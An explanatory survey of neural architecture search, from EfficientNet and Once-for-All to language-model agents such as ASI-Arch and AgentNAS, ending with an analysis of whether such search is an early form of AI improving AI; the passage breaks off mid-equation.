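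The constraint squares width and resolution because doubling either one quadruples the computation, while doubling the depth doubles it. Trying combinations of values on B0 gave $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$. At $\phi = 4$, the network is therefore 2.1 times as deep and 1.5 times as wide as B0, its images are 1.7 times as large on each side, and it needs about 14 times as much computation.

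B0 is 77.1% accurate, and B7, the largest, is 84.3% accurate. B7 matched the best published result with 8.4 times fewer weights. Tan and Le expected even better results from tuning the three constants on a large network, but thought this would take too much compute. The scaling rule also improved MobileNets and ResNet, so its benefit did not depend on starting from a searched network.

### One supernet for many devices

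With MnasNet's method, engineers must run a new search for each device and then fully train the resulting network. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a single supernet. Engineers can then extract a network for each device and use it without further training.

The supernet has five units with two, three or four layers each. Every layer has three possible widths and three possible filter sizes, or nine combinations, so the number of networks is

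$$(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

The subnetworks all share the same 7.7 million weights. A 5×5 filter is the center of a 7×7 filter, adjusted by a small learned matrix. A shallower unit keeps only the first layers, and a narrower layer keeps only the channels with the largest weights.

Training so many overlapping networks at once works badly because they interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues therefore train the largest network first, then add networks with smaller filters, then ones with fewer layers, and finally ones with narrower layers. The smaller networks also learn to imitate the largest one's outputs. Without this gradual training, the network they selected for a Pixel 1 phone was 72.4% accurate instead of 76.0%.

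To prepare for extraction, they measure the accuracy of 16,000 sampled networks and fit a small predictor to the results. They do this only once, and it takes 40 GPU-hours. For each device, they add a table of how long each operation takes, then use an evolutionary search to look for the network with the highest predicted accuracy within the time limit.

The table shows their estimates for the Pixel 1. The figure for MobileNetV3 leaves out its search.

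| Network | Accuracy | Latency | GPU-hours, 1 device | GPU-hours, 40 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 66 ms | 150 | 6,000 |
| ProxylessNAS | 74.6% | 71 ms | 500 | 20,000 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 75.2% | 58 ms | 180 | 7,200 |
| Once-for-All | 76.0% | 58 ms | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Once-for-All, 75 more epochs per device | 76.9% | 58 ms | 1,315 | 4,240 |

On these figures, Once-for-All uses less compute than ProxylessNAS when there are at least three devices, and less than training the hand-designed MobileNetV2 separately for each device when there are at least nine.

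Part of the accuracy gain comes from how the networks were trained. Cai and colleagues could not reach the same accuracy when they trained their selected architectures from scratch, so the supernet's long training and the imitation of a larger network must have helped. MobileNetV2's accuracy also rose from 72.0% to 73.5% with 1,200 GPU-hours of training instead of 150.

### The Evolved Transformer

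The transformer, which Google researchers designed by hand in 2017, consists of repeated blocks, each with two main parts. In self-attention, each word gathers information from other words. In the feed-forward part, two fully connected layers process each word separately. For translation, a stack of these blocks called the encoder processes the original sentence, and another called the decoder generates the translation.

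*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer, running it directly on English-to-German translation. The search space held about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ models, and the search started from copies of the transformer. It needed this starting point, because in trial searches that started from random models, the best results had an average perplexity of 5.23, worse than the unmodified transformer's 4.75.

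"The Evolved Transformer" tested proxy tasks that needed less compute, such as training on part of the data, but none predicted the final results well enough. Instead, every candidate trained for a limited time and continued only if it beat the average of the current population. In the main search, more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates stopped at the first such check. The search still used 979 million training steps, enough to train more than 3,000 base-size transformers to completion.

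The winning model added wide convolutions, parallel branches and gated linear units (layers in which one set of outputs controls how much of another passes through) to the lower part of each block. The upper part stayed almost identical to the transformer. The improvement in BLEU, the translation score, was largest for small models:

| Weights in the transformer (millions) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Difference |
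|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 210 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

So, Liang and Le emphasize that their model matched the largest transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. They also claimed a record BLEU score of 29.8, but a hand-designed convolutional network had already reached 29.7. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported 29.2 for a well-trained ordinary transformer and 29.7 for a smaller one picked by random search from a transformer with shared weights. Better training and simple resizing had brought the ordinary design within 0.1 BLEU of the searched one.

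The Evolved Transformer's advantage shrank as models got larger. Developers were then moving to much larger language models, and none of the best-known ones adopted its block. Most hand-designed changes to the transformer were not adopted either. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested many proposed changes under the same conditions and found that a large share brought no improvement.

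### Primer

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched at a lower level. Its candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, so the search could change the inside of self-attention. Of random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% broke down within five minutes of training, and this search also had to start from copies of the transformer. It tried about 25,000 programs for an average of 1.1 hours each, or roughly 1,150 days in total on one TPUv2 chip.

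Two changes produced most of Primer's benefit. One squares the output of the activation function in the feed-forward part, replacing $\max(0, x)$ with $\max(0, x)^2$. The other adds a small convolution after each of the three arrays that self-attention calculates for a word, called the query, the key and the value. The convolution mixes a word's array with those of the two words before it.

People picked these two changes from a longer list. The winning program also multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect, and shared weights between queries and keys, which usually made results worse. David So and colleagues tested the changes one at a time and recommended only the two that helped reliably.

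The Primer paper's main claim is that Primer matches T5, a Google language model, with 4.2 times less computation. The paper's own figures show that most of that saving comes from using the original T5 as the baseline instead of T5++, which adds three improvements that were already known.

| Perplexity to reach | T5 | T5++ | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 chip-hours | 4,600 | 3,800 |
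| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The known improvements alone made T5 3.4 times as efficient. Primer was only 1.2 times as efficient as T5++ at the first target, but twice as efficient at the second, harder one. In a separate test with 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third as much computation as a standard transformer, but that comparison did not include a baseline with the known improvements.

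In an independent test, Zhao, Lu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from squaring the activation (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They trained models with 1.2 billion weights at Tencent and compared each modification with a modern baseline. Squaring the activation raised average accuracy on 12 language tests from 48.3% to 48.8%. The gain exceeded the variation among three baseline runs but was not statistically significant after correcting for the 19 modifications tested. They did not test Primer's convolution.

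Zhao and colleagues also write that Google's PaLM model adopted the squared activation, but PaLM's technical report describes SwiGLU instead. NVIDIA did use the squared activation in its Nemotron-4 models of 2024. SwiGLU, which is now standard in many language models, came partly from search. It combines a gated linear unit with swish, which Google researchers found by automated search in 2017, though others had already proposed the same function without using search.

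### What people designed in the meantime

While searches refined convolutional networks, people designed an alternative. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language transformer processes words. When trained on very large datasets, it outperformed the best convolutional networks of the time. A search in NASNet's space could not have found it, because self-attention was not among that space's 13 operations.

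Convolutional networks then recovered through manual redesign. In 2022, researchers at Meta and Berkeley started with a ResNet-50 and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% through modern training alone. They then changed the architecture step by step, borrowing ideas from vision transformers such as larger filters and fewer activation functions. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, slightly above a vision transformer of similar size.

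### Searching for faster language models

Recent architecture searches for language models often start with a trained model and look for parts to replace or remove. For each part of every layer, NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) prepares several substitutes that need less compute or memory, and also considers leaving the part out. It trains each substitute separately to reproduce the original part's output, which avoids training every combination. An optimization program then picks the combination that should lose the least quality while meeting memory and speed requirements, and a final round of training helps the chosen parts work together.

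NVIDIA used Puzzle to shrink Meta's Llama 3.1 from 70 billion to 51 billion weights. NVIDIA reports that the smaller model fits on a single H100 GPU, processes text 2.17 times as fast and keeps 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. The extra training used 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for the original model.

Jet-Nemotron (2025), also from NVIDIA, keeps the feed-forward weights of a trained model frozen while it searches for the few layers that need full attention. The other layers use a type of linear attention that NVIDIA's researchers designed by hand, which takes less computation. They claim that their 2-billion-weight model is as accurate as leading models of its size and generates text up to 53.6 times as fast. That figure applies to very long inputs, for which full attention is slowest.

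Liquid AI, an American start-up, searches for architectures and then trains them from scratch. Its STAR method (2024) encodes a model's operations and connections as a string of numbers and evolves the string to optimize quality, size and memory use. For the company's LFM2 models (2025), the search measured speed and memory use on the kind of processor found in phones. The resulting design is a simple mixture of short convolutions and a few attention layers. Liquid AI says the models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as other models of similar size.

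These models are real products, but all the speed comparisons come from the companies that sell or promote them. Developers of the largest commercial models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how much automated search was used to design them.

### Why search stayed close to existing designs

Search has become a normal way to fit a known design to a particular chip, time limit or memory limit, but it has not produced a new family of networks comparable to the transformer. One likely reason is that testing candidates takes so much computation. Training the version of Primer with 1.9 billion weights took about 72,000 hours of chip time. Primer's search tried 25,000 candidates, and testing that many at this size would take about 200,000 years on one chip. Fitting a known design to a device avoids most of this computation because candidates can inherit trained weights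 and their speed can be measured in moments.

Hand design did better partly because people can choose a few ideas for good reasons and test them at several sizes, while a search needs many trials and so has to rely on small ones. Cost alone does not explain the difference, since people cannot afford thousands of large training runs either.

Small trials can mislead. A wider feed-forward part improved Primer greatly at 35 million weights but helped less in larger models. Tan, Chen and colleagues found that searching on small image tasks did not work when latency mattered, because the network had to be enlarged afterward. Zhao and colleagues found that one modification to a language model clearly improved accuracy at 1.2 billion weights, but training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion. Another raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on the language tests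 by 16 points, so a search that judged candidates by their loss could easily have kept it. Both modifications were designed by hand, so the problem is not specific to search, but a search that picks the best of thousands of candidates is more exposed to it.

Hardware also favors familiar designs. On one programmable chip, every filter in the network that Once-for-All selected was 3×3, although larger ones were available, because the chip's circuits suited that size. On an Intel processor, more than half of the operations used larger filters. Transformer language models benefit from existing hardware too, since GPUs are very good at the large matrix multiplications that make up most of their computation. A search that measures speed on existing chips will tend to reject an unusual design that runs slowly on them, even if it would do well on hardware built for it.

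## What can language-model agents design that earlier searches could not?

Most earlier searches picked parts from a list that people had drawn up. A language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, writes the network's code itself, so it can use any operation it can program. AutoML-Zero and Primer had also searched over programs, but they changed instructions at random, which usually breaks a long program. A language model's attempts work far more often because it has learned from published code and papers.

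The networks that agents have designed so far mostly combine known parts in new ways. Some are better than the hand-designed networks they started from, but the measured gains are small, and luck could explain much of them.

### ASI-Arch's starting point

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, ASI-Arch, which searched for better forms of linear attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for full attention but only doubles it for linear attention, because linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory of the earlier words.

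ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed form of linear attention. DeltaNet's memory is a matrix $S$, which changes with each new word:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $k_t$ is the word's key (where to store it), $v_t$ is its value (what to store), and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to update. The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the memory currently returns for that key. For a key of length 1, if the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, an update with $\beta_t = 0.5$ changes the stored value to 4.

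### The loop, step by step

Each round of ASI-Arch's search goes through these steps:

1. The program picks one of the ten best designs so far as the parent, and four of the next 40 as further examples.
2. A language model reads summaries of these designs and their results, along with relevant ideas from a collection of nearly 100 papers on linear attention.
3. The same model proposes a change, explains the reason for it and writes the code for the new layer.
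4. Another model compares the proposal with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it is only a variation. Further checks reject code that is too slow on long texts or that lets the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
5. The program trains a small network with 20 million weights on about 1 billion tokens. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error log and repairs it.
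6. A language model compares the result with those of the parent and closely related designs, and the program stores this analysis for later rounds.

Three equally weighted parts make up a design's score:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

The first two parts measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and on benchmark tests, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ limits the effect of extreme values. The third is a mark from another language model, based on novelty and complexity as well as results. Liu, Nan and colleagues added this mark because a search that maximizes test scores alone may raise the scores without finding better designs. But a design can then become a parent partly because a language model rates the idea highly. The mark's influence grows over time, because the sigmoid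 flattens the differences between designs once most of them do well.

People still set many of the limits. The agent must keep the layer's inputs and outputs, the network's width and the number of attention heads. The layer must process text in chunks and cannot use full attention. Within those limits, the agent can invent a calculation that nobody put on a list, whereas NASNet's controller could only choose from 13 listed operations. But the search changes only one kind of layer in a network that people designed.

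### How 1,773 designs became five

ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs at the small size, using about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per design. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. Liu, Nan and colleagues removed designs that were too complicated or had too many weights, then trained about 400 of the rest at 340 million weights, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours, or 25 per design. They counted 106 as better than the hand-designed baselines and chose five for longer training.

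The 20,000 GPU-hours equal about 830 GPU-days, less than half of what NASNet's search used, though NASNet's GPUs were presumably much slower. The two stages account for all of these hours, so the total seems to exclude the final training runs and the computing needed to run the language models.

A revised version of the paper, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, gives 105 designs instead of 106, probably because its list of results no longer includes SpectralContextMixer. That design's loss at the small size was 5.15, clearly worse than DeltaNet's 4.57.

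Liu, Nan and colleagues also claim to have found the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose linearly with GPU time. A linear rise is weak evidence of anything special, since any search strategy, even random choice, will produce one if every attempt has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline. Nor does one success per 190 GPU-hours mean that the best design keeps improving steadily.

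#### Do the small tests predict the larger ones?

The search relied on testing very small networks on only 500 questions from each benchmark. For a network that answers 37% correctly, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points on one benchmark, or 0.8 points on the average of seven. Using the same questions for every design reduces the noise in comparisons, but some of the top scorers among the 1,773 designs will still have ranked that high partly by luck.

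In the published results, small-scale test scores did not predict which of the surviving designs would do best at a larger size. In the revised list, the 13 designs with the highest small-scale scores averaged 43.5% after training with 340 million weights, and so did the 13 with the lowest. HyenaMAFR had the highest score at the small size (40.7%) but an ordinary one at the larger size (43.4%). The small tests may still have been useful for removing bad designs, because all of these designs had already survived the selection, which weakens any correlation.

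The advantage also shrank as the networks grew. The largest reduction in training loss compared with Gated DeltaNet, an improved hand-designed version of DeltaNet, was 0.26 at 20 million weights and 0.08 at 340 million. The advantage of ContentSharpRouter, one of the five finalists, fell from 0.26 to 0.05. The Evolved Transformer's lead had similarly shrunk with size.

### What the new designs contain

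The five finalists all keep DeltaNet's memory and add other routes for the data, such as a short convolution or a direct copy of the input. A small gate weights each route's contribution according to the text.

FusionGatedFIRNet replaces the gate's usual softmax with a separate sigmoid for each route, so two routes can both have a weight of 0.9. Fair DARTS had made almost the same change in differentiable search. Another finalist, HierGateNet, sets a minimum share for each route so that none shuts down completely.

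Convolutions, gates and DeltaNet's memory rule all existed before the search, and the developers' own analysis supports the objection that ASI-Arch mostly recombined published ideas. The analysis traces 51.7% of all 1,773 designs to the collection of papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments, and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, the share traced to new ideas was 6.6%.

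Human researchers also build on published work, so recombination doesn't make the designs useless. But it undermines the comparison with AlphaGo in the paper's original title. AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated a world champion in 2016, became famous for a move that experts found strange and later admired. Experts would have recognized a design that places a convolution beside an attention layer and balances them with a gate.

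### ASI-Arch, ASI-Evolve and the gain of 0.97 points

ASI-Arch is easy to confuse with ASI-Evolve, a later system from an overlapping group of researchers. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the same loop, also applied to training data and learning algorithms. Its main architecture result is a gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the 0.34-point gain over DeltaNet from Mamba2, another hand-designed network.

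The designs behind this figure came from ASI-Arch's search. Xu and colleagues report the same 1,773 rounds, 105 successful designs and five finalists, which Liu, Nan and colleagues had named in July 2025. The first ASI-Arch paper tested these finalists with 340 million weights. The 0.97 comes from a later test with 1.3 billion weights, whose results table appears in both the revised ASI-Arch paper and *ASI-Evolve*.

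The two papers give different token counts for training the larger networks. The revised ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion, drawn from a 100-billion-token collection, and *ASI-Evolve* gives 100 billion. Someone may have confused the size of the collection with the amount of training.

| Network | Average accuracy, 340 million weights (8 tests) | Average accuracy, 1.3 billion weights (14 tests) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 1.3 billion weights |
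|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.54% | 51.04% | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.32% | 50.46% | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84% | 51.38% | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 48.51% | 51.48% | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 48.34% | 51.61% | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 48.29% | 52.01% | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 48.24% | 51.79% | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 48.18% | 51.11% | 16.26 |

The 0.97 gain is for the best of the five. On average, the five beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points and Mamba2 by 0.22. AdaMultiPathGateNet did worse than Mamba2. Choosing the highest of five noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement, so the averages are a fairer guide.

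#### Is the gain larger than chance?

Neither paper reports how much the final scores vary between training runs with different random seeds, so readers cannot directly tell whether the 0.97-point gain is more than chance. The scores appear quite noisy. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Gated DeltaNet scored 7.9 points above DeltaNet at the smaller size and 6.6 points below it at the larger one. A 6.6-point change on this test alone moves the 14-test average by 0.47 points, about half of the claimed gain.

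BoolQ also inflated the first paper's result. PathGateFusionNet beat DeltaNet by 1.97 points with 340 million weights, but by 1.07 points without BoolQ. All five finalists were also compared with the same single DeltaNet training run, so if that run scored low by chance, all five gains are too large.

Trying more changes also makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Primer's squared activation brought a gain about half this size, which was not statistically significant once they allowed for the 19 changes they had tried. ASI-Arch tried 1,773, so its results would need a stricter correction.

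The perplexity scores are better evidence of a real improvement. All five finalists predict Wikipedia text better than all three hand-designed networks, although HierGateNet's perplexity is only 0.01 lower than Mamba2's. FusionGatedFIRNet's is 5% lower. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, so it is usually steadier than accuracy on a few hundred questions. So the designs are probably somewhat better than DeltaNet at predicting text, but the evidence that they answer questions better is weak.

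Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the new designs might also run slower than the best hand-designed networks. The extra routes add calculations, and ASI-Arch doesn't write the low-level GPU code that makes hand-designed attention fast.

#### Repeating the search

The revised ASI-Arch paper adds two runs of the whole search, each with 120 results and a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their best scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. So the search can make similar progress more than once, though these runs do not test whether the final 1.3-billion-weight networks would score the same again.

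A third run used papers that GPT-5.5 had collected instead of the hand-picked ones, and reached 2.55. The difference from the other runs is too small to show that the automatic collection was better, but the search evidently did not need people to choose the papers.

None of these runs shows how much the language model's reasoning contributed. Measuring that would require comparing its designs, at equal GPU time, with random changes to DeltaNet or with designs from a language model that sees no earlier results. Liu, Nan and colleagues report no such comparison. DeltaNet may have been easy to improve on, since 76% of the designs beat it at the small size.

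ASI-Evolve's results suggest that this kind of loop helps more with preparing training data than with designing architectures. Xu and colleagues had it design ways to clean training data, and a 3-billion-weight model trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13% on 18 tests, compared with 40.17% for the original data. That gain of 3.96 points is about four times the gain from its architectures, though the architectures were evaluated on different tests.

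### Agents with stronger models

Later projects have used stronger language models and compared their agents' designs against harder baselines. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents designed networks that match or beat hand-designed ones.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 agents that all use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After each agent has proposed one design, the program favors agents whose ideas have worked well but also tries those it has rarely used. The team has only 80 attempts, while ASI-Arch made 22 times as many. It works with networks of about 150 million weights and scales the best design up to 1.3 billion. The main baseline, GDN2, is a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet and a harder target than the original DeltaNet.

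The agents may change how the layer stores, updates and reads its memory, but the depth, width and feed-forward parts of the network stay the same. Although the language model is much stronger, the researchers still gave the agents only one part of an existing kind of network to redesign.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a minimal version of this loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent edits a single file, the script that trains a small language model. The program runs the new script for five minutes on one GPU and measures the model's performance on validation text. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise returns to the previous version. This allows about 12 attempts an hour, or nearly 100 in eight hours.

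The measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

If a model gives a probability of 1/16 to the four-letter word that comes next, encoding the word takes 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower values are better, and unlike perplexity per token, bits per byte stays comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

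The agent can edit the whole training script, including the learning rate and the optimizer, so a better score may not come from a better architecture. The time limit also favors changes that help quickly. A larger network that would score higher after a day of training may score lower after five minutes, and a faster GPU could change the ranking.

Keeping every improvement also means that if an ordinary script gets a lucky result, later scripts have to beat that result, even if they are better on average. AmoebaNet's search avoided this problem by always discarding its oldest network.

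Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) claim in *AutoResearch-RL* that they improved on autoresearch by also training the agent through reinforcement learning, and that they beat random search in about eight hours on one GPU. Their results are not credible. The paper describes adjusting the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic does not release. The authors also argue that any difference in score between two scripts with the same time limit and hardware reflects a real difference in capability, which ignores random variation between runs.

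### Letting a model design the space and a search explore it

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* offers better evidence on how language models compare with conventional search, because its system, AgentNAS, uses them one after the other. The experiment runs in three phases:

1. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine the data and propose up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training settings. After at most 160 trials, the program fully trains the best eight and keeps the one with the best validation result.
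2. The language model divides this network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each.
3. An evolutionary algorithm, the same kind that found AmoebaNet, looks for the best combination, again with at most 160 trials.

Twenty slots with eight options each give 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. In an early trial, the developers gave each operation its own slot, which produced up to 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to search well. They therefore had the model write whole modules whose parts already fit together.

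AgentNAS was tested on 17 tasks, most of them using data very unlike ordinary photographs. For seven tasks, the agents were not told what the data represented. They received only the name "TASK_X", the shapes of the inputs and outputs, and a few technical details. They could examine the data, but worked out the subject of only one of these tasks, which was to predict the results of chess games.

The table shows error rates for six of the 17 tasks. Each comes from a single run.

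| Task | Best published baseline | Language model's network | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 19.39% | 16.74% | 15.50% |
| Spherical (photographs projected onto a sphere) | 48.23% | 45.08% | 38.71% |
| Language (the language of encoded words) | 2.08% | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 6.37% | 8.35% | 8.04% |
| MultNIST (arithmetic with handwritten digits) | 1.90% | 3.54% | 3.53% |
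| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 31.17% | 33.84% | 31.39% |

AgentNAS beat the best published baseline on 11 of the 17 tasks. The language model's network had already done so on ten of them before the search began, so most of those wins came from the model's design. The search then lowered the error on 15 of the 17 tasks, though sometimes by very little.

In further tests on six tasks, the language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress. Switching to the evolutionary search at that point improved the designs further. The developers' explanation is that each proposal is close to an independent guess, so the model doesn't systematically test which choices work well together. An evolutionary search does this well, but it needs a limited set of options to choose from.

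AgentNAS tried at most 320 networks per task, while einspace, one of the strongest earlier methods on these tasks, tried 500 to 1,000. But the comparison is not fully controlled, because the baseline results come from earlier papers with different training settings, and the language model chose AgentNAS's settings as well as its networks. According to the developers, separate tests showed that most of the gain came from the architecture.

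The approach also depends on the language model. All five models the developers tried could design a good starting network, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable set of slots. In earlier searches, people had to define the slots themselves, and they usually had to design a new search space by hand for each new kind of task. Designing the search space is the clearest case of agents doing something that earlier searches could not.

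### EvoTreeNAD and the choice of what to develop next

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a language model write complete networks from scratch and then modify them. The program keeps every design in a family tree, and the main question is which branch to develop next.

One option is to follow the branch with the best single design, but that design may have been lucky. Another is to follow the branch with the best average, but this penalizes a branch for failed experiments even if it also produces excellent designs. EvoTreeNAD instead averages only the top fraction of each branch. In this example the fraction is one half:

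| Branch | Scores of its designs | Best | Average of all | Average of top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
| C | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.63** | 0.65 |

Each rule picks a different branch. EvoTreeNAD would develop branch B, which has produced good designs more than once. The program restarts from the root of the tree every round, so it can return to a branch it passed over earlier.

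In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, this rule did better than following the best design, following the best average, or asking the language model for new networks without giving it any history. So at least in this experiment, the search strategy improved on what the language model could do alone.

The final networks had an average error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100. On six medical imaging tasks, Yu, Jiu and colleagues also report better results than the strongest baseline they list. They chose three finalists on training and validation data before measuring anything on the test set, which makes a lucky test score unlikely.

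The CIFAR-10 result beats the earlier searches in their comparison, but ProxylessNAS had come within 0.03 points of it in 2018, and a year later Yang and colleagues did better with a random architecture and an elaborate training recipe. The training recipes and network sizes differ, so the results can't be used to rank the architectures. Still, the freedom to write any network in code has not yet produced a clear advance on this benchmark.

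## Is architecture search an early form of AI improving AI?

The idea that machines could design better machines is much older than NASNet. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

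Good's argument depends on the designer improving as well as its designs, and an architecture search algorithm can design good networks without getting better at designing them. Architecture search still resembles the start of the process Good described, because an algorithm designs neural networks that sometimes beat those of experts.

### From AutoML to "AI-generating algorithms"

Google presented its work on architecture search to a general audience in May 2017 under the name AutoML. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, described the networks found by search as "on par with" the best that experts had designed. They mainly presented search as a way to save labor. GoogLeNet, one of the company's hand-designed image networks, had taken years of experiments. They hoped that search would let non-experts design networks for their own needs,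 and did not claim that the controller was improving itself. Six months later, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, acknowledged that the first results came only from small academic datasets.

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber AI Labs, made architecture search one of three pillars of a plan for general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. His "AI-generating algorithm" would search for architectures, learn the learning algorithms themselves, and generate the tasks and environments to learn from. People would no longer have to invent each part and then work out how to combine them.

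Clune's main evidence came from the history of the field. For decades, people wrote rules by hand to pick out edges and textures in images, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features replaced those rules. He expected search to replace hand-designed architectures in the same way "in the years and decades to come", and pointed to the records AmoebaNet had set. However, most of AmoebaNet's gain on ImageNet came from enlarging the network by hand, and developers later built large language models on the transformer, which was also designed by hand.

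Clune also cites biological evolution, which he calls a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", as evidence because it produced the human mind. Given enough compute, an AI-generating algorithm could therefore succeed without being intelligent or going through Good's loop of self-improvement.

### Four premises

To count architecture search as an early form of Good's loop, we need four premises:

1. The searcher is itself an AI system.
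2. It makes better AI systems than people do.
3. What it makes improves the searcher.
4. The gains compound.

Good's intelligence explosion requires all four conditions. If only the first two are met, one AI system has helped to build another, but the process may stop there.

The controller that searched for NASNet's architecture was itself a neural network, so it counts as AI by any usual definition. But its intelligence contributed little, since the simple evolutionary algorithm behind AmoebaNet found networks that were about as accurate.

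DARTS is a harder case because it has no separate designer. Gradient descent adjusts the architecture along with the weights. If this is AI improving itself, then so is all training, and the claim becomes trivial. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, makes a similar point in a 2026 Live Science article, *Could AI ever build itself?* He notes that computer systems have improved themselves for decades, and that both evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning work this way. The language-model agents that now write architectures are the clearest examples of an AI system acting as the designer.

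Architecture search took over a task that skilled researchers had done, and it often did better than they had at designing networks that must run quickly on a particular phone. This is the best evidence for calling it AI improving AI. But people had chosen the operations, the overall layout and the training recipe, and in the DARTS search space a random architecture did almost as well as a searched one. The second premise, that search does better than people, therefore holds for choosing among known parts, but so far there is little evidence that it holds for inventing a new kind of network.

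### Does the product improve the searcher?

The third premise is false for most architecture searches. NASNet classifies images and can't propose an architecture, so making it more accurate doesn't improve the controller that designed it.

The 2016 search for a recurrent cell came closer. The controller, a small LSTM, designed a cell that predicted text better than an LSTM. Zoph and Le could in principle have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and run the search again. But the second round would probably have gained little, because a better controller would only have reduced the number of candidates to train, and random choice already did fairly well in such search spaces.

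A language model can in principle design its own successor, since it can write the code for a new language model. ASI-Arch's agents already design layers for language models. But for such a system to improve itself, developers would have to train a full-size model with the new layer, and that model would have to be better at designing layers than the one before it. The tests of ASI-Arch's finalists did not measure how well they design layers.

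Live Science describes another experiment from 2026, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a language model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. Planning experiments from earlier results is different from having the improved model take over the research.

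#### A loop through the whole field

Perhaps AI can improve AI without any single system carrying out every step. Better architectures lead to better language models, researchers use those models to write code and plan experiments, and some of the experiments produce better architectures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. AgentNAS, in which Claude drafts a search space for an evolutionary algorithm to explore, is a small example of language models feeding back into architecture search.

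This is the best argument for the third premise, but such loops are not unique to AI. Better computer chips also help engineers design the next ones by running the design software, and nobody expects an explosion from that alone. A loop through the whole field almost certainly exists, but whether it has unusual effects depends on its strength, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

### When gains compound and when they fade

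Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much compute to reach. Suppose the number of researchers and computers stays fixed. A simple model then needs two lines:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + k A_n^{\varepsilon}$$

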